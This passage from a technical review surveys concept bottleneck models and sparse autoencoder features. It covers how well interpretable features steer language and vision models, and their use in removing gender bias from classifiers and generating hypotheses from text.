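Accuracy stayed at about 78%. These percentages count any increase in loss, however small, and the average worst increase was only 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Harm also tended to be greater when the listed concepts explained less of the task. This is worrying for label-free models because nobody has checked whether their concept lists are complete. Both remedies also need true concept values during training, which label-free models don't have.

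### Bottlenecks made from discovered concepts

The label-free models above take their concepts from a language model, so the concepts may not be the ones the classifier uses. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the classifier itself. Its model, UCBM, uses CRAFT's non-negative factorisation to find concept directions in the classifier's activations. Each concept's score is the cosine similarity between its direction and the activation for the whole image. UCBM subtracts a learned threshold from each score, keeps the k highest results and sets the rest to zero. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class. The selection depends on the image, so UCBM can use a stripes concept when classifying a tiger but drop it for a pineapple.

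The table compares accuracy and the average number of concepts that affect the score of any class for a given ImageNet photograph.

| Model | ImageNet | Birds | Scenes | Concepts used per ImageNet photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% | – |
| Label-free bottleneck | 78.1% | 74.4% | 50.7% | 4,238 |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8% | 75.4% | 51.7% | 3,019 |
| UCBM without selection | 79.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% | 3,000 |
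| UCBM | 79.3% | 75.0% | 51.2% | 42 |

UCBM loses at most 2.5 points compared with the original network while using very few concepts on ImageNet. But on birds, it uses about a third of the concepts on its list.

Schrodi and colleagues checked for leakage by replacing the discovered directions with random ones. As they lowered k, accuracy fell quickly with random directions but stayed high with discovered ones. So a small k stops the final layer from reconstructing the whole activation from arbitrary directions. It doesn't guarantee that any single score is free of leakage, since the fox bottleneck had only two concepts and leaked badly.

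UCBM's concepts are unnamed sets of image crops, so the standard test doesn't apply. In one of two other interventions, Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a picture of a saw, and the picture's similarity to the matching concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. This is some evidence that the concept represents the blade, but not that the final layer uses the concept properly.

They also edited the final layer's weights, as Oikarinen and colleagues had done with their label-free model. They showed GPT-4o a misclassified photograph, its five most important concepts and their contributions, and asked for new weights that would fix the error without affecting other images. Some of the suggested changes were too large, so they used the training set to find a safe fraction of each. In one case, the model had classified a sea turtle as a volcano. GPT-4o proposed raising one concept's weight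 for the turtle class by 0.056, and applying three quarters of that increase corrected the error. Similar edits changed one prediction from eel to tench and another from goose to flamingo.

The edits changed overall accuracy by at most 0.006 percentage points, so they did no noticeable harm. But three successes are little evidence, and an edit can succeed whatever the concept means. Raising the turtle class's weight on any concept active in the photograph will raise the turtle score, whether the concept is a flipper or blue water. A better test would check whether the same edit also fixes other misclassified turtles that show the concept.

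De Santis et al. start from the classifier's own concepts too, but give them names and labels. To build their model, M-CBM, they train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and drop features that are rarely active. GPT-4.1 names each remaining feature from ten images that activate it and ten that don't. It then labels up to 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25, by whether they show the concept. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class.

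Using the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck would be simpler, but De Santis et al. regard each name as only a hypothesis about its feature. They instead train a new score on images marked for the named concept, so that the score matches the name more closely. If GPT-4.1 calls the sand feature from the camel example "desert", the new score should learn to respond to deserts, even if the original feature also responded to beaches. The resulting bottleneck may be easier to understand than the original classifier, but it may describe that classifier less exactly than the original features would.

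To limit leakage, M-CBM draws the images for marking from across the classes, so that a concept doesn't become a stand-in for one class, and it restricts how many concepts contribute to each decision. When models use equally few concepts, De Santis et al. report that M-CBM is consistently more accurate than earlier bottlenecks and predicts its concepts better. However, its final layer still takes continuous scores as input, like those that caused problems in the label-free models.

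GPT-4.1's marks would make the standard test possible, since they supply a value to insert for each marked image. The result would depend on the marks' accuracy, and showing GPT-4.1 images in grids is cheaper but slightly less accurate than showing them one at a time. People could check a few hundred of the marks first, which would take far less work than labelling every concept from scratch.

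## Whether interpretable features are also steerable

Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders comes from the hope that interpretable features can also be used to steer the model. For example, amplifying a feature that represents legal language should make the model write like a lawyer. Several research groups have measured both properties and found that interpretable features tend to steer slightly better than others, but many hardly steer at all.

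### Steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a language model include a given concept in its answers without making those answers worse. It covers four layers across two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer, all taken from the automatically generated names of SAE features.

The steered model answers ordinary requests, and a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 in three ways: how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the request (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

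3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A normal answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, and so does one that repeats the concept until it stops making sense. The researchers choose the steering strength on half of the requests and report the score on the other half.

For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. SAE features were worse at both steering and detecting concepts than difference in means, which uses the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. The comparison isn't even, because difference in means used 144 machine-written examples per concept, half of them without the concept, and the SAEs had none. But the concepts came from the SAEs' own feature names, which should have helped the SAEs if the names were accurate.

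*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 methods with the same kind of score. The table shows how much some of them improved on the unsteered model for 50 concepts. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detecting and producing a concept, and A-PSR learns how strongly to steer at each token. The random control is difference in means with shuffled labels.

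| Method | Overall gain, Gemma 2 2B | Overall gain, Gemma 2 9B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature with the concept's name | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
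| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Random control | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The SAE features barely outperformed the random control. In the larger model, steering with the named feature lowered relevance and fluency each by more than it raised the concept score.

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat, since developers train these models to follow instructions. It is the right comparison for someone who wants to control a model, but it reveals little about the features, because a model can mention baseball when asked whether or not steering any one feature would make it do so. The comparisons with difference in means and the random control are more relevant to whether a feature is actionable.

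### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied to AxBench in 2025, arguing that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. A feature that detects a concept in the input often doesn't make the model write about that concept. For example, one feature is active on "on" but promotes phrases like "the basis of". They proposed an output score, which rates a feature by its effect on the model's output, to filter out features that only detect. The last two SAE rows in the table fit this argument, because choosing the feature that best detects a concept did not improve steering.

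Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the output score with a selection rule of their own. Their rule amplifies a feature and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, using

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ,

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. It then selects the features that change C_k most, in either direction. Suppose k is 2 and the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, so C_k is 1.04. If amplifying the feature changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, C_k becomes 1.55, a change of 0.51.

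| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C_k | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by C_k at least doubled the average AxBench score, even though C_k doesn't depend on what a feature is supposed to mean. Many unselected features probably fail because they hardly affect the output. The gain from selection may be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues sorted the features into tiers and kept whichever tier steered best. The highest score is still only 0.4 out of 2.

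In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed both how features were named and how they were selected. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". A feature predicted a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable, dropped features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature.

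With these changes, SAE features in Gemma 2 9B came close to LoRA, though not to prompting. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected only for how well they matched a tag were also surprisingly good at steering the model toward the tag's subject. Some of the failures on AxBench may therefore come from badly named features. But the method depends on user-supplied concept labels and tests only the features that best match a tag, so the results are evidence that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that a typical named feature does.

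### Ninety sparse autoencoders

Wang and colleagues also tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a detection test of the features' names, and steering with the AxBench score on 100 features from each SAE.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when they agree on every pair of SAEs, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

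The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54). τ was −0.22 for SAEs with about 520 active features and −0.05 for those with about 820, but with only 15 SAEs at each level, neither value is clearly different from zero. Jørgensen and Hansen found indications that both sparse and less sparse SAEs can be used for steering.

These correlations compare whole SAEs, not individual features. Suppose one SAE has 60 interpretable features and 60 steerable ones, with little overlap, and another has 20 of each. The first SAE is both more interpretable and more steerable, but knowing that one of its features is interpretable would not help us predict whether that feature is steerable.

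Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes once they select the most effective features. But the correlation they give, −0.069, is between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improves its steering score. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40, the second gains a smaller percentage but is still better for steering. The result therefore means that interpretability doesn't predict the percentage gain from selection, and it leaves open whether interpretability still predicts steering afterwards.

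### Four groups of vision features

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues measured both the interpretability and the steerability of each feature. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a layer of CLIP's image encoder. They then used CLIP-Dissect to name each feature from a list of 1,197 visual concepts, and took the strength of the match as the feature's interpretability score.

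To measure steerability, they connected the encoder to LLaVA, showed it a blank white image and asked for a one-word description. They set one feature to a high value, then used a model to score how similar LLaVA's word was in meaning to the feature's name. Amplifying the feature named "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "dishwasher", while amplifying the one named "plant" made it answer "fruit".

| | High steerability | Low steerability |
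|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Low interpretability | 25.0% | 36.3% |

Only 18.8% of the features scored high on both interpretability and steerability, close to the 17.0% we'd expect if the two properties were unrelated. Features with high interpretability were only slightly more likely to have high steerability than the rest (49% compared with 41%).

The percentages are only relative, because "high" means above the average for this SAE. If every feature became twice as steerable, the percentages would stay the same. The averages were also low. In the paper's main comparison, the SAE scored 0.15 for interpretability and 0.20 for steerability on scales from 0 to 1, so a feature could be above average and still have a poor name.

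Kulkarni and colleagues say the 25.0% steer well but represent abstract or composite things with no clear meaning. But a feature counts as steerable only if the word LLaVA gives resembles the feature's name, so many of these names may be roughly right even though they match the images poorly.

### Missing concepts and a repair

The same SAE lacked many concepts that people might want to use. Kulkarni and colleagues counted how many entries in five lists matched at least one feature, according to CLIP-Dissect.

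| List | Concepts found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (visual concepts) | 1,153 of 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM's list for ImageNet | 3,445 of 4,729 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER's list for ImageNet | 4,333 of 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 1,857 of 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words, longer list | 5,596 of 20,000 | 28.0% |

The results for the two ImageNet lists are the most worrying, because the SAE was trained on ImageNet. The low share for 20,000 English words is less surprising, since many common words don't describe anything visible. These counts are rough. CLIP-Dissect always returns a name, which can make coverage look too high. It also gives each feature only one name, so if it names a feature "sofa", "couch" may appear to be missing.

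Kulkarni and colleagues' repair, called CB-SAE, removes the features with the lowest combined scores and keeps 30,000 features. It then adds a small concept bottleneck for the concepts on the user's list that the remaining features lack. Like the label-free bottleneck, it uses CLIP's scores as concept labels. It is also trained so that the concept scores can be recovered from the reconstructed activation, which is meant to make the new units good for steering.

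| Units | Interpretability | Steerability, other features at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Removed features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New bottleneck units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Across three models, CB-SAE improved interpretability by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. But nearly all of the improvement in this table comes from dropping the features that scored worst on the same kinds of measure, since the kept features alone have almost the same averages as the complete CB-SAE. The new units contribute more to coverage, and they may inherit CLIP's tendency to recognise a concept from its context.

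### Removing and injecting enriched features

An October 2026 experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* started with features that were unusually strongly associated with a concept, defined as a particular next token. If "York" is the next token 1% of the time in general but 50% of the time when a feature is active, the feature's enrichment is 50. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M and took the 150 most enriched features from each layer. After they excluded concepts that were too rare in the test texts and features without a suitable control, 405 of the 600 features remained.

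They subtracted each feature's contribution from the activation and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the concept and everything else. The test statistic is

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE,

where ΔL_C is the increase in prediction loss where the next token is the concept, ΔL_other is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. Ablation supports the feature if S is above 1.96 and ΔL_C is positive. For example, if removing the "York" feature raises the loss by 0.30 before "York" and by 0.05 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10, S is 2.5 and the feature passes.

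Ablation supported 45% of the features and only 0.5% of the matched controls, which were about as active but had other top concepts. This is strong evidence that enrichment is informative about a feature's effects, since removing an equally active feature almost never did the same specific damage. The researchers changed several parts of the analysis after seeing an earlier result, but the earlier result was similar, at 46% against 7%.

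They also tried injecting each feature where it was normally inactive. This helped to predict the concept for 65% of the features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Overall, 70% of the features passed at least one of the two tests. The injection test was not part of the original plan and had no matched controls, so some features may have passed it for reasons unrelated to their concept.

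The researchers also ablated the direction that most directly raises the concept token's logit, as a positive control to see how often the ablation test misses a real effect. Removing this direction should hurt predictions of the concept more than it hurts other predictions.

| Model and layer | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
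|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls and supported 40% of the features, so failing the test there is some evidence against a feature. But the positive controls were directions chosen for their strong effect on the token, and the test may still miss real features with weaker effects. In layer 8 of the larger model, removing the control direction usually had the wrong effect, so we don't know how sensitive the test was and can't conclude much from a failure. The successes are still informative because the matched controls hardly ever passed.

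### Damage to other abilities

Steering with an actionable feature must also do little unrelated damage. AxBench checks only relevance and fluency, so Yang and colleagues added nine other measures, covering knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, unsafe answers and needless refusals. They express the loss on each measure as a share of its full range, then average all eleven losses.

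Every activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage. A-PSR, for example, scored higher than prompting on AxBench in the table above, but its average loss across the eleven measures was 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one. Damage generally grew with steering strength.

The average arbitrarily treats a loss in mathematics as equal to a loss in fluency, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them, and in 89% to 92% when the weights were concentrated on a few measures.

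Some weak pushes had the side effect of raising the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but pushing the opposite way removed or reversed the gain. The steering directions probably overlap with something the model uses to answer the questions, because a push that merely disturbed the model should have had similar effects in both directions.

Damage can also depend on the input. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller model requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English, the named SAE features produced their concepts about as well, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.15 to 0.31. An experiment that used only English would have underestimated the damage.

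### Removing concepts from images

Image classifiers make it possible to measure damage without a language model as judge. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, take the final activation h of an image encoder and remove a concept direction v of length one:

h̄ = h − (v · h)v.

A small classifier then predicts the class from h̄. *Collateral damage* is the drop in accuracy on images that never had the concept. *Steering disparity* is the share of the concept's harm to accuracy that remains after removing the concept. If a printed watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and removing its direction brings accuracy back to 84%, the disparity is (90 − 84)/(90 − 60) = 0.2.

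All the directions come from labelled examples. The SAE methods combine features according to the labels, so they test whether SAE features can be combined into good directions, not whether a feature steers on its own. The table shows results for photographs of celebrities, where the task is to predict gender, and for pictures of cats with a "husky" watermark. The first two columns use the encoder DINOv2 and the last two use SigLIP.

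| Method | Concept detection (AUC), celebrities | Collateral damage, percentage points | Watermark detection (F1) | Steering disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Difference in means of SAE features | 0.83 | 16.2 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Sixteen selected SAE features | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| SAE features weighted by detection | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
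| Main direction of paired differences (LAT) | 0.56 | 2.77 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer it well. LAT was poor at detecting the watermark but removed 96% of its harm, while the sixteen selected SAE features detected it best but removed only 35%. Blurred and noisy images showed this even more clearly. Nearly every method detected shot noise perfectly, but none removed more than 7% of its harm, possibly because noise destroys details that changing a single direction cannot restore.

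Weighting SAE features by how well they detect the concept did the least collateral damage to the celebrity photographs. But removing a direction that the classifier ignores would do no damage either. For each of the 39 concepts, this method's direction was almost identical to its direction for at least one other concept, with an average cosine similarity of 1.00, so removing it can hardly remove only "glasses" or "moustache". Zaigrajew and colleagues could not measure how well the removal worked on the celebrity photographs, because these don't come in pairs with and without each concept.

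### Why the estimates differ

The studies use different features, choose steering strengths differently and set different standards for success.

| Study | Features or directions | Strength | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Taken from lists of SAE feature names | Best of several | High ratings for the whole answer |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 50 best matches to human tags | Best of 20 for each feature | High ratings for the whole answer |
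| Kulkarni and colleagues | All 65,536 in one SAE | Fixed | One word similar to the name |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | 150 most enriched in each SAE | The feature's own contribution | A specific change in prediction loss |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | Directions built from labels | The whole component along the direction | Accuracy restored, with little damage |

Different standards for success explain much of the gap between the low AxBench scores and the 0.45 for enriched features. Suppose a feature triples the chance of a word from 0.1% to 0.3%. With enough text, a test based on prediction loss could detect this, but most answers still wouldn't contain the word, so they would score 0 on AxBench. Under the three-factor account of steering, the same feature might have a large effect in a context where the word was already fairly likely.

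Most SAE features have little effect when steered, so a study that tests every feature will find a larger gap between interpretability and steerability than one that starts with the best candidates. The gap also depends on how researchers choose those candidates. The enriched features were strongly associated with the *next* token, so the selection already favoured features related to the output.

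Testing every feature at the same steering strength can underrate good features. Suppose one feature scores 1 at a strength of 100 but 0 at 400, where the text breaks down, and another scores 0 at 100 and 1 at 400. Using either strength for both gives an average score of 0.5, while choosing the better strength for each gives 1. Trying many strengths can also produce a high score by chance, so Jørgensen and Hansen chose each feature's strength on some requests and measured its score on others.

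Errors in naming and judging can make an effective feature look ineffective. If a feature named "camel hump" reliably produces text about sand, a judge looking for camels will give it a low score. Yang and colleagues describe a check of the AxBench judge, a language model, in which five people rated 30 answers each. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. The judge therefore agreed with people only moderately, about as well as they agreed with each other.

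Averaging many answers reduces random errors but not a bias that the judge applies to all of them. The remaining random errors make the link between interpretability and steering look weaker than it is. If the true correlation were 0.5 and 60% of the variation in each score were real, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Better measurement might not close the whole gap between interpretability and steering, though. The SAEs with partly frozen decoders showed that interpretability scoring doesn't test the direction used for steering.

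## Putting discovered concepts to use

A feature that steers a model poorly may still help someone repair a classifier, study a collection of texts or play better chess. These uses have practical measures of success, and they don't all require the same things to be true of a concept.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) repaired a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses using their biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly by gender alone. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

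The classifier works from the activations of the language model Pythia 70M. The repair method, called SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each SAE feature in the language model affects the classifier's loss, m. If a feature has strength a, removing it changes the loss by about

(dm/da) × (0 − a).

For example, if a is 4 and the slope dm/da is −0.2, removing the feature would raise the loss by 0.8. The slope can change between a and 0, so Marks and colleagues compute it at ten points in that range. They found 67 features with large effects.

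For each of the 67 features, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

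The table shows results on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means that the classifier ignores gender. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
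| Baseline using a list of concept vectors | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the repaired classifier was about as good as one trained on balanced data. Choosing the features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. Marks and colleagues tried to apply SHIFT to neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

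SHIFT works only if all three claims about a feature hold. The regularity has to hold in new biographies, and the classifier has to use the feature, or removing it would change nothing. The name has to be accurate enough to show whether the feature is relevant to the task. Naming a feature "female pronouns" or "women's biographies" would lead to the same decision to remove it. Mislabelling a patient-care feature as one about women would be more harmful, because removing it would make nurses harder to recognise.

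The method doesn't require anyone to know the bias in advance, but the experiment didn't test it without that knowledge. The researchers who judged the features had created the gender bias themselves, so they knew what to look for. An auditor with a real classifier might not recognise an unfamiliar shortcut. The experiment also covers only one pair of professions and one very small model, whose SAEs leave 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Nobody can inspect the part of the computation that this error carries. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps the same classifier again with a specialised SAE, and has to show such errors as separate terms that affect the output.

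### A bottleneck that relearns gender

Anyone can read a concept bottleneck's list of concepts and delete the suspicious ones, so it might seem a simpler way to remove bias. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tried this with a version of the label-free bottleneck in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. The task was to recognise 200 actions, such as frying, in 20,792 photographs of people. GPT-3 supplied 1,976 concepts, mostly objects and places, and CLIP scored them.

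Bias amplification is how much stronger the link between actions and gender is in the model's predictions than in the true labels. For example, someone might guess a person's gender correctly 70% of the time from the model's predicted action, but 62% of the time from the true action labels after random errors are added to make them as inaccurate as the predictions. The bias amplification would then be 8 percentage points.

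The table also shows results after adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the model's output while the model learns to make that prediction harder.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy, adversarial | Bias amplification, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.1% | 8.7 | 42.8% | 7.2 |
| Bottleneck with sparse weights | 41.5% | 8.2 | 40.1% | 6.9 |
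| Bottleneck with only the k highest scores | 43.4% | 7.8 | 42.7% | 6.3 |

The sparse bottleneck reduced bias amplification by only half a point and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Leakage is a likely reason. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The 307 smallest contributions together had about as much effect as the eight largest. With only the top 25 concepts, the model predicted "cooking" instead. Someone who read only the top concepts would therefore have missed part of the reason for the prediction.

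To find concepts to delete, Tong and colleagues trained the bottleneck to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Some were unsurprising, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but "clay" and "a mat" were among the strongest signs of a man. Deleting gendered concepts and retraining did not reduce the bias. Tong and colleagues suggest the model had learned to get the same information from other concepts. Setting 50 concepts to zero without retraining lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6 points.

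In SHIFT, by contrast, retraining on biased data didn't make the classifier rely on gender again, possibly because SHIFT had removed most of the features with large effects. The bottleneck still had more than 1,900 scores, each of which could carry a little information about gender. Deleting concepts by name therefore requires not only the three claims but also that the remaining concepts can't replace the deleted ones.

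Keeping only the k highest concept scores for each photograph worked better than sparse weights, but a small k still reduced accuracy, to 37.5% with 30 concepts. Adversarial training made bias amplification 28% lower than in the ordinary network and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. This is a useful improvement, but adversarial training needs gender labels and doesn't use the names of the concepts, so the study is weak evidence that naming the concepts helps to remove bias.

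### Finding hypotheses in texts

Discovered concepts can also help us learn about the data instead of a model. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, ask which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps.

An embedding model first turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and an SAE trained on these vectors learns about a thousand features. A regression then predicts the outcomes y from the feature strengths Z by minimising

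(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ Σ |βⱼ|.

The penalty sets most of the weights β to zero, and the researchers adjust λ to keep exactly as many features as they want, such as 20. In the last step, GPT-4o compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and suggests three names for the feature. HypotheSAEs keeps the name that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks".

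A name can fit its feature imperfectly and still give a good hypothesis. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

where

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the named concept, share where the feature is inactive).

Suppose headlines that activate a feature win 65% of their comparisons and the rest win 45%, so S(feature) is 0.20. The feature and the named concept each occur in 10% of headlines. If precision and recall are both at least 0.9, δ is at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and the named concept must make a difference of at least 0.09. If either falls to 0.7, δ is 0.33 and the result no longer guarantees any difference. Many automatic names are less accurate than this, so the hypotheses need a separate test.

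For that test, GPT-4o-mini marked which of 20 hypotheses applied to each text in a held-out set. A regression on all 20 together then tested which ones predicted the outcome, with a threshold of p < 0.0025 to account for the number of hypotheses. The table compares HypotheSAEs with three other methods, one based on topic clusters and two that rely more on language models.

| Texts | Outcome | Training texts | Held-out texts | Significant, HypotheSAEs | Significant, best other method |
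|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines, in pairs | Which got more clicks | 8,800 | 4,400 | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Speeches in the US Congress | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 12,000 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Altogether, 45 of HypotheSAEs' 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 20 to 24 for each of the other methods. Two of those methods learned from at most 20,000 texts because they are expensive to run. That limit can't explain the result for headlines, where every method could use all the training data and the gap was largest. For the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while the slowest method took 15 hours and cost $70.

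Many of the hypotheses went beyond earlier research on the same data. An older study of Congress listed 300 phrases typical of one party, such as "oil companies" for Democrats. In a larger run, HypotheSAEs produced 33 significant hypotheses, and 28 remained significant after controlling for those phrases. One was that the speaker *criticises* oil companies, which is easier to interpret than the phrase alone.

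Counting significant hypotheses probably overstates how much the method found. Six of the 15 restaurant hypotheses are about bad service or rude staff. The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers in the period studied (2005–07), so the pattern may only reflect who was running the sessions. Testing on held-out speeches couldn't reveal this because they came from the same Congress. One remedy is to compare only speeches given under similar conditions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds such conditions into the regression step.

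Hypothesis generation requires a real regularity and an accurate name for it, but the model need not use the concept. Whether surprise attracts clicks depends on readers, not on the embedding model. The name matters more here than in SHIFT because it is the result. The main weakness in the evidence is that GPT-4o-mini decided which texts matched each name. If it marks every dramatic headline as "surprising", the hypothesis could pass the test even if drama, rather than surprise, attracts clicks.

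Researchers have started to adopt the approach, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) develops it for economics. But SAEs may not remain the best tool for it. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) introduces ExperiGen, an agent-based method that found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size.

### Discovering unknown concepts or acting on known ones

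HypotheSAEs did well while other results for SAEs were disappointing. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to whether the concept is already known. In detection and steering, a person names a concept and the method has to find it or produce it, whereas in hypothesis generation the method has to discover the concept itself.

The negative results they discuss all concern known concepts. In 2025, Kantamneni and others tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations, even when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. In response to these results and poor results on AxBench, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability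 team announced the same year that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that an SAE's features contain less information about a text than the activation they reconstruct. This explains why SAEs have no advantage when there is plenty of data. SAEs could still help when data are scarce, because a few clean features could be easier to learn from than thousands of activation values that each mix several concepts. The tests with few examples are therefore stronger evidence against SAEs.

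Errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. If a "surprise" feature misses half of all surprising headlines, it is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the idea of surprise. The researcher can then label headlines for surprise directly, without the feature.

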